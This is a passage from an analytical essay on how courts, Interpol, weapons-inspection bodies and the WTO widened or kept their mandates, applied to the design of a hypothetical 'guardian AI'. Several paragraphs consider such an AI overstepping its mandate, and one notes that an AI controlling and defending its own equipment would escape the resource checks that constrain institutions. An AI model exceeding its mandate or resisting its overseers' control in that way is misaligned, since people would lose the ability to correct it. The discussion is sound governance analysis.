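The same kind of habit can make an organisation do too little. In 1994 UN officials in New York judged the killing in Rwanda by the rules of peacekeeping, which called for neutrality and the consent of the parties. They treated the early massacres as part of a civil war and did not press for intervention, while militias murdered hundreds of thousands of people. In that account, the officials applied rules they sincerely believed in to a case the rules did not fit, and nobody was seeking a bigger budget or more autonomy. A guardian AI could do too much or too little for the same reason.

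### Judges and big steps

When Congress is stuck, someone harmed by an agency can still sue it. But for forty years after *Chevron* (1984), American courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), the Supreme Court applied this rule even to statutes that set the limits of an agency's own jurisdiction, so agencies had much of the power to decide how far their own authority extended (*Kompetenz-Kompetenz*).

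The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case brought by herring fishing companies that objected to paying for government-required observers on their boats. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion. Earlier rulings that relied on *Chevron* remain in force, so the decision did little to undo expansions that courts had already approved.

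It may also matter less in practice than both sides expected. In *Deference Realities*, Stiglitz (2026) compared how agencies fared in court across three historical periods and warned that the link between deference law and case outcomes is unclear. Judges who want to uphold a rule can usually find that the agency's reading is the best one.

The major questions doctrine is a stricter check that requires an agency claiming a power of vast economic and political significance to point to clear authorisation from Congress. The Supreme Court is especially suspicious when the agency has newly found the power in an old statute. In 2023 the Court blocked President Biden's plan to cancel about $430 billion in student debt, which relied on a law that allowed the government to "waive or modify" loan rules.

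In the numerical example, a court that strikes down the agency's move to 60 returns policy to 50. The two chambers could not have done that, because the Senate would have refused. After the ruling, the Senate needs the House's agreement to go any higher, so gridlock now protects the statute from the agency. But it also protects the statute when the world has changed and the agency was right to respond. In 2022, for example, the Court used the doctrine to reject a plan to cut greenhouse gases by moving power stations away from coal, and Congress had no agreed replacement.

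### The tariff case

The most important recent ruling of this kind concerned President Trump's tariffs. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 allows the president to respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad by, among other things, regulating imports. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and the trade deficit and became the first president to use the law to impose tariffs, which covered goods from nearly every country. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 per cent at one point.

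In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, six Supreme Court justices held that the law does not authorise any tariffs. They reasoned that the power to regulate does not normally include the power to tax, and that the government could not name another statute in which it did. The same clause covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax.

The six justices in the majority split evenly over the major questions doctrine, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains. Chief Justice Roberts, with Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, thought the doctrine ruled out the tariffs and made no exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. Justice Kagan, with Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough to rule them out. Justice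 Kavanaugh, joined in dissent by Justices Thomas and Alito, argued that tariffs are a traditional way of regulating imports and that Congress had clearly authorised them. The ruling therefore binds lower courts on the meaning of the 1977 law but does not settle whether the doctrine applies to presidents.

The case shows why an executive who can veto bills is so hard to correct. Congress originally kept the power to end an emergency by a vote of both chambers, without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that such votes were unconstitutional, so ending an emergency now takes a bill that the president can veto. In 2025 the Senate voted to end the emergencies behind several of the tariffs, but the House did not take up those resolutions, and the president would have vetoed them if they had passed. Courts eventually stopped the tariffs, but importers paid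 them for about a year while the cases went on.

The president then turned to a 1974 trade law that allows a temporary import duty of up to 15 per cent. The duty lapses after 150 days unless Congress extends it. Congress had to overcome a veto to stop the emergency tariffs, but it could let the new ones expire by doing nothing.

The major questions doctrine works best against sudden leaps, such as the claim that a law nearly fifty years old authorises a worldwide tariff. An agency that interpreted its powers a little more broadly every year might never take a step large enough to trigger the doctrine, and by the time anybody added the steps together, each would be established practice. If the makers of a guardian AI required explicit permission for major new actions, they would need somebody other than the AI to compare each action with the original mandate rather than with last year's practice.

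## How can member states misuse a neutral police organisation?

Interpol has barred itself from political work since 1956. Some members still send it requests that look like ordinary police business in order to pursue critics who have fled abroad. This is capture, and it does not require anyone to read Interpol's rules more broadly.

### Red Notices, diffusions and Article 3

Interpol passes information between the police forces of 196 countries but cannot arrest anyone. Each country has a national bureau connected to the General Secretariat in Lyon.

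A Red Notice is a request to police worldwide to find and provisionally arrest a person, usually pending extradition. Interpol publishes it at a member's request, and each country decides whether to act on it. A diffusion is a similar request that a national bureau sends directly to countries of its choice. According to Interpol's *Compliance and review*, other members cannot see a requested Red Notice until the Secretariat has approved it, but a diffusion for a wanted person reaches its recipients by email straight away, with a warning that the legal review is unfinished.

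Article 3 of Interpol's constitution forbids the organisation to undertake "any intervention or activities of a political, military, religious or racial character". Article 2 requires it to work in the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

Some offences are political by definition. Interpol excludes treason, espionage and desertion outright, according to Global Law Experts. Other cases mix politics with ordinary crime, as when an opposition leader has taken bribes. For these, Interpol staff apply the predominance test, judging whether the political side outweighs the ordinary criminal side. Without assessing guilt, they consider the nature of the offence, whether the person is an activist or a refugee, and whether the request came during political unrest or a dispute between states.

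The test works well when the politics are obvious. Bosnia sought a Red Notice for the former separatist leader Milorad Dodik for allegedly attacking the constitutional order. Interpol refused under Article 3, according to a statement from Serbia's interior ministry reported in Red Notice Law Journal's *Bosnia, INTERPOL and politically motivated Red Notices* (2026). Other governments can also object. Britain reportedly asked Interpol in October 2026 to reject any Argentine requests over an oil project off the Falkland Islands (Sanguinetti, *Argentina seeks INTERPOL action linked to Falklands Sea Lion project*, 2026). A government that wants a critic arrested therefore has good reason to choose a charge that doesn't look political.

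### How a critic becomes a wanted fraudster

Igor Pestrikov was a major shareholder in a Russian company whose magnesium and rare earths were partly used in military equipment. The government wanted to nationalise the company. In June 2022 the authorities accused Pestrikov of abetting the misappropriation of funds, and he fled to France. Disclose's *How Moscow tracks down its opponents thanks to Interpol* reports that Russia then sent a diffusion, a request to other countries through Interpol, for his arrest.

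Fraud is a crime everywhere, so a request that alleges it looks routine. The Ukrainian theatre director Eugene Lavrenchuk had publicly called Vladimir Putin a criminal, and Russia accused him of fraud at a Moscow theatre. Belarus used tax charges against the exiled filmmaker Andrei Hnyot. Verfassungsblog's *Repression Through Interpol* (2026) calls those charges fabricated.

Under Interpol's data rules, staff generally assume that a member state's submission is reasonable, according to *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026), a report for the research and advocacy group Freedom House. This is sensible in an ordinary burglary case, because Interpol has no detectives to investigate the crime again, but it also helps a government that is willing to lie.

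Interpol's Notices and Diffusions Task Force then screens the request, using software to flag risks. Its lawyers and police officers can ask the national bureau for more evidence. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan put its staff at 45. Interpol issued a record 15,548 Red Notices in 2024, according to Red Notice Monitor's *Increasing number of Interpol Red Notices issued*. That is about 345 for each staff member, and the unit also had to handle diffusions, requests it refused and older notices due for another check.

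The task force refused or cancelled 2,462 red notices and diffusions in 2024, up from 1,598 in 2023. Only 305 of them failed under Article 2 or Article 3, according to NGM's *Deleted or cancelled Interpol notices and diffusions in 2024*. This suggests that the total is not evidence of strict political screening.

Once an alert is out, other states and private firms act on it. Italy jailed Lavrenchuk for 35 days and then kept him under house arrest for two months. Hnyot spent a year in detention. Pestrikov could not leave France for nearly two years. JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents* reports that he also could not rent a flat and that his bank accounts were frozen. Each of these actions may be reasonable for an official or a bank that sees only an alert about fraud.

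### The leak of January 2026

On 26 January 2026 the BBC and the French investigative outlet Disclose published findings from thousands of internal Interpol files leaked by a whistleblower. Disclose's *Revelations on the misuse of Interpol by the world's most repressive regimes* reports that about 86,000 Red Notices were in circulation and that the public could see fewer than a tenth of them. Russia had the most Red Notices in September 2024, with 4,817, and also had 5,240 diffusions for wanted people. Peru came second, so a high count does not by itself prove abuse.

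Interpol had placed Russia under special checks in March 2022, soon after the invasion of Ukraine. Its headquarters had to approve every Russian diffusion, and a few months later it also began checking the Moscow bureau's messages. The checks caught some flagrant cases. Between January and April 2024, Interpol blocked fourteen Russian requests, seven of them against the judges and prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Putin. But Interpol still approved about 90 per cent of Russia's requests. When people challenged Russian alerts, they won about half the time.

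Red Notice Monitor's *Reform on paper* calls the gap between those two figures the clearest available measure of false positives. The gap is strong evidence that the screening misses political cases, but it doesn't show how many, because people with good cases and good lawyers are more likely to complain. The complaints unit reviewed 194 files linked to Russia in 2024, equal to about 2 per cent of the roughly 10,000 Russian alerts in circulation, and nobody has independently checked the rest. If half of the reviewed files broke the rules, they would account for about one alert in a hundred.

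In January 2025 Interpol staff recorded "flagrant violations" by Moscow, including messages about people who had criticised the war. Later that year Interpol quietly dropped some of the extra checks, according to the BBC. Disclose's reports differ on whether Interpol eased the checks or lifted them altogether. Charlie Magri, a lawyer who used to work at Interpol, told Tatlow (2026), in *Interpol meets in Hong Kong as regimes weaponize its powerful 'notices'*, that even specialists are not sure.

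Interpol told the BBC that some of the accusations reflected a misunderstanding of how its system works or contained factual errors. It says it reviews every request carefully and that its notices regularly lead to the arrest of murderers and other serious criminals. It will not publish figures by country or name the states under "corrective measures", its term for extra supervision or suspended access. It argues that confidentiality keeps those states cooperating and avoids politicising the process.

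Some evidence supports Interpol's gentler approach. An Interpol official described one bureau where 30 to 40 per cent of notices over six months had broken the rules, many of them aimed at activists and critics. Under supervision, the rate fell to zero within two years. Magri, Bromund and Grossman object in *Corrective Measures and the Problem of Transparency at INTERPOL* that the policy treats abuse as ignorance of the rules, which is implausible when a state repeatedly targets its opponents. The bureau may have stopped the abuse, or it may have learned which requests would pass, as EU legislators did with their preambles. Interpol did not name the country, and outsiders cannot tell which happened without knowing the country and seeing its later requests.

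### Messages and stolen cars

National bureaus can also write to each other directly. In February 2023 Moscow asked police in Armenia and Germany for information about Armen Aramyan, without mentioning that he was an exiled journalist. It also asked Turkey about two prominent opponents of Putin and got detailed replies. A state can use messages like these to help locate someone without issuing a notice that the person could challenge.

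Member states exchanged more than 28 million direct messages a year by 2021, and they have since made these messages harder to inspect. In 2024 they restricted the General Secretariat's access to them. At Marrakech in November 2025 they placed a similar restriction on the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files (CCF), which hears complaints. The CCF may now read direct messages only if a recipient agrees or if it learns of a possible violation. Bromund, Magri and Grossman, in *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute*, conclude that the channel is effectively free from oversight unless somebody alerts the commission or copies in the Secretariat. The target of an improper message has almost no way to learn of it, although there is a reasonable case for keeping police messages private.

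Member states can also misuse Interpol's list of stolen vehicles, as Belarus did. In August 2024 police stopped the opposition figure Veronika Tsepkalo at the border between Albania and Greece because her car was on the list. After the misuse came to light, Interpol took nearly two months to remove 83 vehicles linked to Belarus.

In December 2026 Interpol's General Assembly, in which each member has one vote, unanimously made the Silver Notice permanent. This alert for tracing criminal assets is the first new category in more than 20 years, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *INTERPOL General Assembly wraps up in Hong Kong* (2026). In a pilot of nearly two years, members used more than 300 silver alerts to pursue assets worth $2.5 billion. Since the members voted for it openly, this is authorised growth, not creep. But a properly approved tool can still be easy to misuse. Ben Keith, a barrister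 who represents people named in Interpol alerts, told Tatlow that a Silver Notice is easier to get than a Red Notice and harder to remove, and that banks may freeze an account as soon as one appears.

### What the files commission can do

The Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files (CCF) can order Interpol to delete data that breaks its rules. The General Assembly elects the CCF's seven members, so the states whose data it reviews also choose who reviews it. The CCF considered five requests at its 1986 session. Red Notice Law Journal's *INTERPOL's CCF annual activity report for 2024* (2026) gives 975 admissible requests for 2017 and 2,586 for 2024.

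*Speech by CCF Chairperson Teresa McHenry and Vice-Chairperson Mohamed Kamara* (McHenry and Kamara, 2025) reports that the commission found that the data broke the rules in about 60 per cent of deletion requests in 2024. Some of those cases were easy because the national bureau had not cooperated at all. The commission found the data compliant in 65 per cent of the harder cases, which include disputes over whether politics predominates.

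That may mean many complaints of persecution are unfounded. It may also mean that a carefully prepared false charge usually survives, because the commission checks only whether the data comply with Interpol's rules. It cannot decide whether the facts are true, whether someone is guilty or whether a country's courts are fair in general. Pestrikov won partly because Russia had carelessly supplied information that the commission called "formulaic", and a more careful false charge would have been harder to reject.

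The commission relies on complaints, so it can miss people who do not file one. Many learn of a notice only when police stop them at an airport, and some cannot afford a lawyer. Others may never find out why a country refused them a visa.

### How late the corrections come

The commission is supposed to decide deletion requests within nine months. Pestrikov waited seven months, but ECBA's *Safeguarding INTERPOL's Systems* (2026), a report by European defence lawyers, says the commission commonly misses the deadline. It also says that applicants usually see the state's answers only in the final decision, when it is too late to reply. McHenry expected delays to get worse in 2025 before new staff and software reduced them.

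Cancelling a notice quickly may not free the person detained on it. Moroccan police detained Idris Hasan, a Uyghur activist, in July 2021 on a Red Notice from China. Interpol cancelled the notice the next month, but Hasan spent 43 months in jail. When Interpol deletes a name from its databases, it tells members to update their own, but it cannot make them release anyone. Other notices stay in force for years. Interpol invalidated its notice for the Turkmen activist Aysoltan Niyazova in February 2026, 24 years after first issuing it. She was detained over it in Croatia in 2022 and again by Polish border guards in September 2025.

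The Marrakech changes may make some cases faster and others slower. The Secretariat must now tell the commission within 45 days whether it holds data on an applicant. In 2024, some of these replies took up to six months. But if the Secretariat is already reviewing the data, the commission must wait for it to finish, and Bromund and colleagues point out that the review has no firm deadline. They fear that someone facing extradition could wait in jail while the commission cannot act. The ECBA is less worried about emergencies, because the commission can still order temporary measures, such as blocking the data. It agrees that the commission cannot examine whether the data are lawful until the Secretariat finishes. How much protection remains will depend on whether the commission uses its emergency power during that wait.

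A guardian AI that acted on reports from communities could be misused in the same way. One community might accuse a rival's vaccine laboratory of making weapons, and if the AI presumed good faith, it could destroy the laboratory before anyone heard the rival's side. The AI could investigate each report far more thoroughly than a staff of 45. It would also have less reason than Interpol to be lenient with members that lie, since Interpol needs their police to keep sharing information. But its makers would have to let it doubt a report that looked entirely in order and treat a community's past false reports as evidence against its next one.

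## Which enforcement and verification bodies stayed narrow, and why?

Interpol mostly has to rely on what its members report, but three international weapons bodies collect their own evidence. They have grown much less than the courts and councils described so far. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a network that detects nuclear explosions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian nuclear material is not used to make bombs. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the destruction of chemical weapons and investigates their use.

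| | CTBTO | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding text | Treaty of 1996, not yet in force | Statute of 1956 | Convention of 1993 |
| Who finds facts | Monitoring stations and a data centre | Inspectors | Inspectors |
| Who judges | Each state for itself; once the treaty is in force, also a council of 51 states | A board of 35 states | A council of 41 states and a conference of all members |
| Who punishes | Members may suspend a state's treaty rights or go to the UN | The board may cut off aid; the UN Security Council may impose sanctions | Members may suspend a state's treaty rights or go to the UN |
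| Who sets the budget | All members | Two-thirds of the board, then two-thirds of all members | All members |

### Two small tremors in China

The test-ban treaty forbids every nuclear explosion, however small. It takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia (which withdrew its own in 2023). Until then, a preparatory commission runs the monitoring network, which detects ground tremors, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. By February 2026 the commission had certified 307 of the 337 planned facilities.

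Host countries own and operate the monitoring stations. The data centre in Vienna shares the results with every member state and filters out events that look like earthquakes or mining blasts. But the protocol printed in CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022) leaves "final judgements with regard to the nature of any event" to the states.

An American accusation put this division of labour under pressure in 2026. On 6 February a US official said that China had secretly tested a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020, which China denies. In response, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026) said that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test. On 17 February another US official gave an exact time and a magnitude of 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test,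 Preparations*. Floyd (2026) then reported two very small seismic events, twelve seconds apart. He said that nobody could confidently determine their cause from this data alone, because both were far below the 500 tonnes of TNT at which the network can identify a nuclear test.

Floyd kept to what the instruments could show, which left the dispute unresolved. On-site inspectors might have learned more, but they have no right to inspect any site until the treaty is in force.

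The drafters set tight limits on those future inspections. Any member may request one, and the council has 96 hours to approve it with at least 30 of its 51 votes. At most 40 people may search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for 60 days, with one possible extension of 70 days, and they may drill only after a separate vote. They may investigate only whether a nuclear explosion took place and, if possible, who caused it, and the host may shield unrelated secrets. A state that makes an abusive request may have to pay the costs and lose the right to ask again. About 250 experts rehearsed an inspection in Namibia in November 2026, according to Kommersant's *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026). Nobody has yet tested these limits on a government with something to hide.

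The network's data now also help with tsunami warnings and research into whale migration, and CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists new tsunami-warning agreements with Cuba and Peru. These uses have grown by agreement and give the organisation no power over anybody.

Members also control the money. They froze the 2026 budget at the previous year's $139.3 million, and by the end of 2025 they had paid about 84 per cent of that year's dues, down from about 94 per cent a year earlier. The European Union's *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-sixth session* (2026) expressed concern that the freeze would affect the upkeep of the monitoring stations. A tight budget makes it hard for an organisation to take on new work, but it can also damage the original work.

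### What the IAEA did after Iraq

The IAEA's statute, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), lets the agency apply safeguards, meaning checks against military use, to its own projects and to any nuclear activity a state asks it to check. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 then obliged members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, each through a separate agreement with the agency.

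Iraq had such an agreement and passed its inspections throughout the 1980s. Inspectors checked the material Iraq had declared against its records, while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium in buildings the inspectors did not visit, some of which were on the same site. The agency learned the scale of this programme only after the 1991 Gulf War.

Its staff sorted the reforms that followed into two groups. They thought existing agreements allowed some measures, such as taking environmental samples at places inspectors could already enter, and began using these in 1995. Other measures needed new legal authority, so the board put them into a model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must report on much more, from uranium mines to centrifuge manufacturing, and let inspectors into more places, usually at 24 hours' notice.

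The first group of reforms expanded inspectors' powers by interpreting existing agreements. In the early 1990s the board affirmed that inspectors could check whether a state's declaration was complete, which they had seldom tried to do, as well as whether it was correct. The agreements support this reading well, since they cover "all" nuclear material in peaceful use. For the larger extension, the agency asked each state for its consent.

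Most states agreed to the Additional Protocol. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counted 137 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the protocol at the end of 2024, and 47 with only the agreement. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines joined the first group in 2025, and Guinea and Somalia in 2026. But a government that wants to hide something can stay out. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 and has never brought it into force.

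Iran also shows how little the agency can do when a state stops cooperating. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later bombed Iranian nuclear sites. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In January 2026 the IAEA (2026) warned Iran that without declarations and access it could not rule out that material had gone missing. Iran replied that the attacks had made normal inspections "legally untenable".

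A second war began on 28 February 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Raises 'Proliferation' Fears Over Iran Sites* (2026) reported that the agency still had no access to some key sites in June. Dawn's *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume* (2026) reported that the agency's director general insisted Iran could not suspend the agreement "under any circumstances". The board passed another resolution. The agency could report what it had been unable to verify, but it could not force Iran to admit inspectors.

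### The vote to name culprits

For most of its history the OPCW monitored governments as they destroyed the chemical weapons they had declared, a task that ended in 2023. When chemical attacks began in Syria's civil war, the organisation sent a Fact-Finding Mission, which could report whether chemical weapons had been used but not who had used them. In 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint UN and OPCW team to identify those responsible. The team blamed Syrian government forces for several attacks and the Islamic State group for others. In November 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the team's work.

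Britain and eleven other countries then requested a special conference of the OPCW's members (Sanders-Zakre, *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*, 2018). The members rejected five amendments and on 27 June 2018 gave the organisation's own staff the power to identify perpetrators in Syria. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute on arms and conflict, records 82 votes in favour, 24 against and 26 abstentions. The proposal needed two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, and it won 77 per cent. But its 82 supporters were only 42 per cent of the OPCW's 193 members.

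The convention's text gives this decision fair support. It lets the conference decide on any matter within the convention's scope, and an annex already required inspectors to report anything that might identify the origin of a chemical weapon. *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (Russian Embassy in Nepal, 2018) argued, among other things, that the OPCW had no right to evaluate the findings of the joint team, which it had not created. Russia also held that only the Security Council could assign blame. A formal amendment would have settled who had the authority, but a single negative vote can defeat an amendment, and Russia would have voted against it.

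The decision therefore falls between amendment and interpretation. The members made it openly, after a debate, and everyone knew what it would change. But the states that lost the vote had not consented to the change, much as Denmark and Sweden had not consented to the European Union's minimum wage directive.

The majority also limited the mandate it granted. Under the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), staff may look for perpetrators in Syria only where the Fact-Finding Mission has found that someone used or probably used a chemical weapon, or in cases on which the joint team never reported. Elsewhere, they may help only when a state asks for help investigating an attack on its own territory. They report to governments and do not punish anyone. Opponents had another chance to stop the work when members set the budget that November, but the conference went ahead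 with the funding.

In April 2020 the new investigators concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in March 2017. A year later the members voted again, this time to suspend Syria's voting rights in the organisation. Since Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government has cooperated with the inspectors.

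### Spying through UNSCOM

After the Gulf War the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find them and supervise their destruction. UNSCOM's inspectors could enter any site without notice, and the Council kept severe sanctions on Iraq while the work went on. The inspectors got rid of tens of thousands of chemical munitions.

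UNSCOM had far stronger powers than the CTBTO or the OPCW, but few resources of its own. Governments lent it most of its inspectors and paid their salaries, and the United States supplied a spy plane. Iraq kept moving documents and equipment ahead of inspections, so UNSCOM accepted help from several governments to listen to Iraqi radio traffic. In early 1999 American newspapers revealed that the United States had used this cooperation to spy on the Iraqi military. The Washington Post reported that American agents had also hidden listening devices in UNSCOM's monitoring equipment without telling UNSCOM.

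The units that hid Iraq's weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so information about the weapons was useful to anyone planning to attack the government. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, and UNSCOM never went back.

This was capture, as at Interpol. The Council tried to prevent a repeat when it created a successor, UNMOVIC, in December 1999. UNMOVIC had the same right to go anywhere, but its inspectors were UN employees paid from Iraqi oil revenue. Its head, Hans Blix, took tips from governments but refused to trade information in return. Its inspectors worked in Iraq from November 2002 until just before the American invasion of March 2003. Blix told the Council that they had found no stocks of banned weapons, although the United States was pressing hard for the opposite conclusion. No comparable spying scandal followed, which suggests that the new rules on staff,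 money and information helped, though the inspections lasted only four months.

### How the Appellate Body lost its judges

Before the WTO's Appellate Body was created in 1995, the losing government could block a ruling. From then on, a ruling took effect unless every WTO member, including the winner, voted to reject it. Under the founding agreement, rulings could not "add to or diminish" members' rights and obligations.

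The most bitter dispute about that limit was over "zeroing", an American method for calculating how far a foreign company sells below its normal price. Suppose a company makes three sales, one at $10 below the normal price, one at that price and one at $10 above it. The differences are $10, $0 and −$10, which average zero. An official who uses zeroing counts the −$10 as $0, so the average becomes $3.33, and the company may have to pay a duty.

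The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against zeroing, relying partly on a treaty requirement to compare prices fairly. The United States answered that negotiators had never agreed to ban the method and had told judges to accept any permissible reading of the anti-dumping rules. One of the Appellate Body's members wrote in 2009 that both sides had substantial arguments. Measured against the three baselines, the text allows either view, the founders disagreed, and the country most affected never consented.

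Three-quarters of the WTO's members could have adopted a binding interpretation to correct the judges, but they never used this power. Appointing judges required consensus, so any one member could shut down the whole body, even though the members had no practical way to correct a single doctrine. The United States began blocking appointments in 2017, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear an appeal. Some governments have since set up an appeal system among themselves, which binds only those that join.

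### Good design or weakness?

A body seems to stay narrow for a while when it has something to measure. A laboratory can test soil for sarin, and an inspector can weigh plutonium. But members of the IAEA and the OPCW wanted the agencies to do more when the measurements did not answer their real question. Weighing Iraq's declared uranium could not show whether Iraq had more elsewhere, and a positive test for sarin does not identify the pilot who dropped it.

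Lack of coercive power is a weaker explanation for staying narrow than it first appears, because a body can expand its authority through rulings alone if governments treat them as binding. The WTO Appellate Body could not punish anyone either, since the winning government imposed any retaliatory tariffs. The European Court of Human Rights has no police, yet its reading of the Convention has widened for decades.

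These bodies stayed narrow even though some of their work had high stakes. The CTBTO's tsunami warnings may be uncontroversial, but findings about Syria and Iran bear on sanctions and war. High stakes may even have helped keep the bodies narrow, because governments with a lot to lose watched closely and insisted on voting. WTO members also had a lot to lose, but they had given up their power to vote a ruling down.

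Separating fact-finding from judgment and punishment probably helped more. An inspector who cannot declare a state in breach has little to gain from defining a breach broadly. But the separation does not control what others do with the inspectors' information. UNSCOM's inspectors also reported to a council of states that decided what to do, and the United States still used their work.

The need for consent best explains how these bodies grew. The IAEA asked each state to accept the protocol, so Iran could refuse it. An organisation that waits for every state's consent will miss some of the worst offenders. The OPCW's members instead held a vote, so Russia could not refuse the organisation's new power over its ally. However, an organisation that acts on a majority vote will impose duties on states that never accepted them.

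Several of these features occur in the same few organisations, so the cases cannot show how much each contributed. The features may also share a cause. Governments probably accepted independent inspectors because the inspectors could do so little on their own. The CTBTO is the clearest example, since it cannot yet carry out the inspections its treaty describes.

Weakness only partly explains why these bodies stayed narrow. Floyd could have endorsed the American accusation against China or dismissed the tremors as natural without any legal power, but he did neither. The IAEA's staff could have claimed that the old agreements already covered everything in the Additional Protocol. UNMOVIC could search anywhere in Iraq, and it resisted a superpower that wanted a particular answer.

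UNMOVIC comes closest of the five bodies to a strong institution that stayed narrow, but its strength lay in its power to inspect. The Security Council kept the power to punish Iraq, and the United States and Britain invaded without the Council's approval. The night watchman would find facts, judge them and use force, but none of the five bodies did all three. Their history gives some reason to trust an enforcer with wide powers of inspection, but it includes no example of one that also held the power to punish and stayed within its mandate.

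## How far can evidence from human institutions be applied to an AI?

The US Commerce Clause, the UN Security Council and the European Union are standard examples of jurisdiction creep because they grew. Their histories show how a mandate can widen, but not how often this happens. Scholars write books about institutions that outgrow their mandates, while those that do the same work for decades get little notice outside their own field. Few people have heard of OTIF, for example, which sets standards for railways in Europe and nearby countries. The weapons inspectors don't correct this selection bias, because they were also hand-picked, in their case for staying narrow.

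### How often do mandates grow?

To estimate a rate of growth, researchers need a sample of organisations that were not chosen because they grew. In *A Theory of International Organization*, Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019) followed 76 international organisations from 1950 to 2010 and recorded which of 25 policy fields each one handled every year. They also sorted the organisations by the wording of their founding documents. General-purpose organisations, such as the European Union, have open-ended aims and a median of ten members. Task-specific organisations have a clearly stated problem to solve and a median of 110 members.

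Between their founding and 2010, general-purpose organisations took on an average of 6.2 extra policy fields, while task-specific ones took on about one. At the yearly rates in the study, a general-purpose organisation adds a field roughly every five years and a task-specific one every 45.

This is some encouragement for a guardian AI with a short list of tasks, although the narrow wording may not be the cause. States that want a narrow body write a narrow text and probably also resist later attempts to widen it. Hooghe and colleagues say that it makes little sense to treat the contract as the cause of the policy portfolio. Their count also misses growth within a field, as when nuclear inspectors gained a good deal of power by starting to look for material that states had not declared, and it includes authorised growth that members openly voted for.

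In *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, Liu (2026) measured what staff do day to day by collecting 630,500 job postings from 234 organisations, dating from 2007 to 2024, and using a language model to sort them by subject. The formal mandates of the World Health Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and educational agency, had stayed nearly constant for decades, but their staff's work shifted considerably. A former leader of the International Monetary Fund told Liu that the fund had not changed its mandate, only what it defined as critical to the economy.

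Only about 60 per cent of the work in the International Atomic Energy Agency's job postings concerned energy. Liu treats the rest, which includes health and agriculture, as outside the core mandate. That overstates the departure from the mandate, because the agency's statute has always included promoting nuclear technology for health and prosperity. Job postings can reveal a change in an organisation's work, but someone still has to compare that work with the organisation's founding text to judge whether it exceeds the mandate.

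Liu also tested what makes organisations change which issues they work on. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, organisations in other fields moved into AI only if their most powerful member, which Liu took to be the one with the largest economy, had started to give AI more attention in its UN speeches. Organisations dominated by the United States did less on climate change after Donald Trump won the 2016 election. This is closer to capture than to a bureaucracy escaping control, although the two can overlap. Officials in both the Biden and the second Trump administrations complained that the IMF was doing too much on climate.

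Of 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 had ceased to exist by 2015. Those with a narrow purpose did so more often than those with a broad one, though technical and scientific bodies survived well. A study of only the survivors will therefore overstate how common broad mandates are. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, classed about 52 per cent of international economic organisations as alive, 10 per cent as essentially dead and nearly 38 per cent as "zombies", which exist but do very little. Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild (2024), in *Governance abhors a Vacuum*, examined 26 major organisations that had closed and found that legal arrangements or assets carried over in 21 cases.

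Decline is therefore common, but it often happens because members stop sending money and staff. A guardian AI that ran and defended its own equipment would be much harder to weaken by withholding resources. These figures also cover only international organisations, so they give no rate for courts or domestic agencies.

### When growth is a good thing

Some growth met needs that the founders would probably have endorsed. If nuclear inspectors had kept checking only what governments declared, they could have missed another secret programme like Iraq's. Because no drafter can foresee everything, agreements are what economists call incomplete, meaning that they do not settle what the parties must do in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, suggest that research on such agreements can help with giving an AI the right aims. Hooghe and colleagues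 argue that the founders of general-purpose organisations leave the aims open on purpose so that members can take up problems nobody predicted, in which case growth may be what the founders wanted.

A mandate that cannot adapt can also fail at its original purpose. Suppose the drafters order a guardian AI to prevent invasions and large-scale bioterrorism, and thirty years later someone plans an attack with a new weapon that fits neither category. A guardian that kept strictly to its list would let the attack go ahead.

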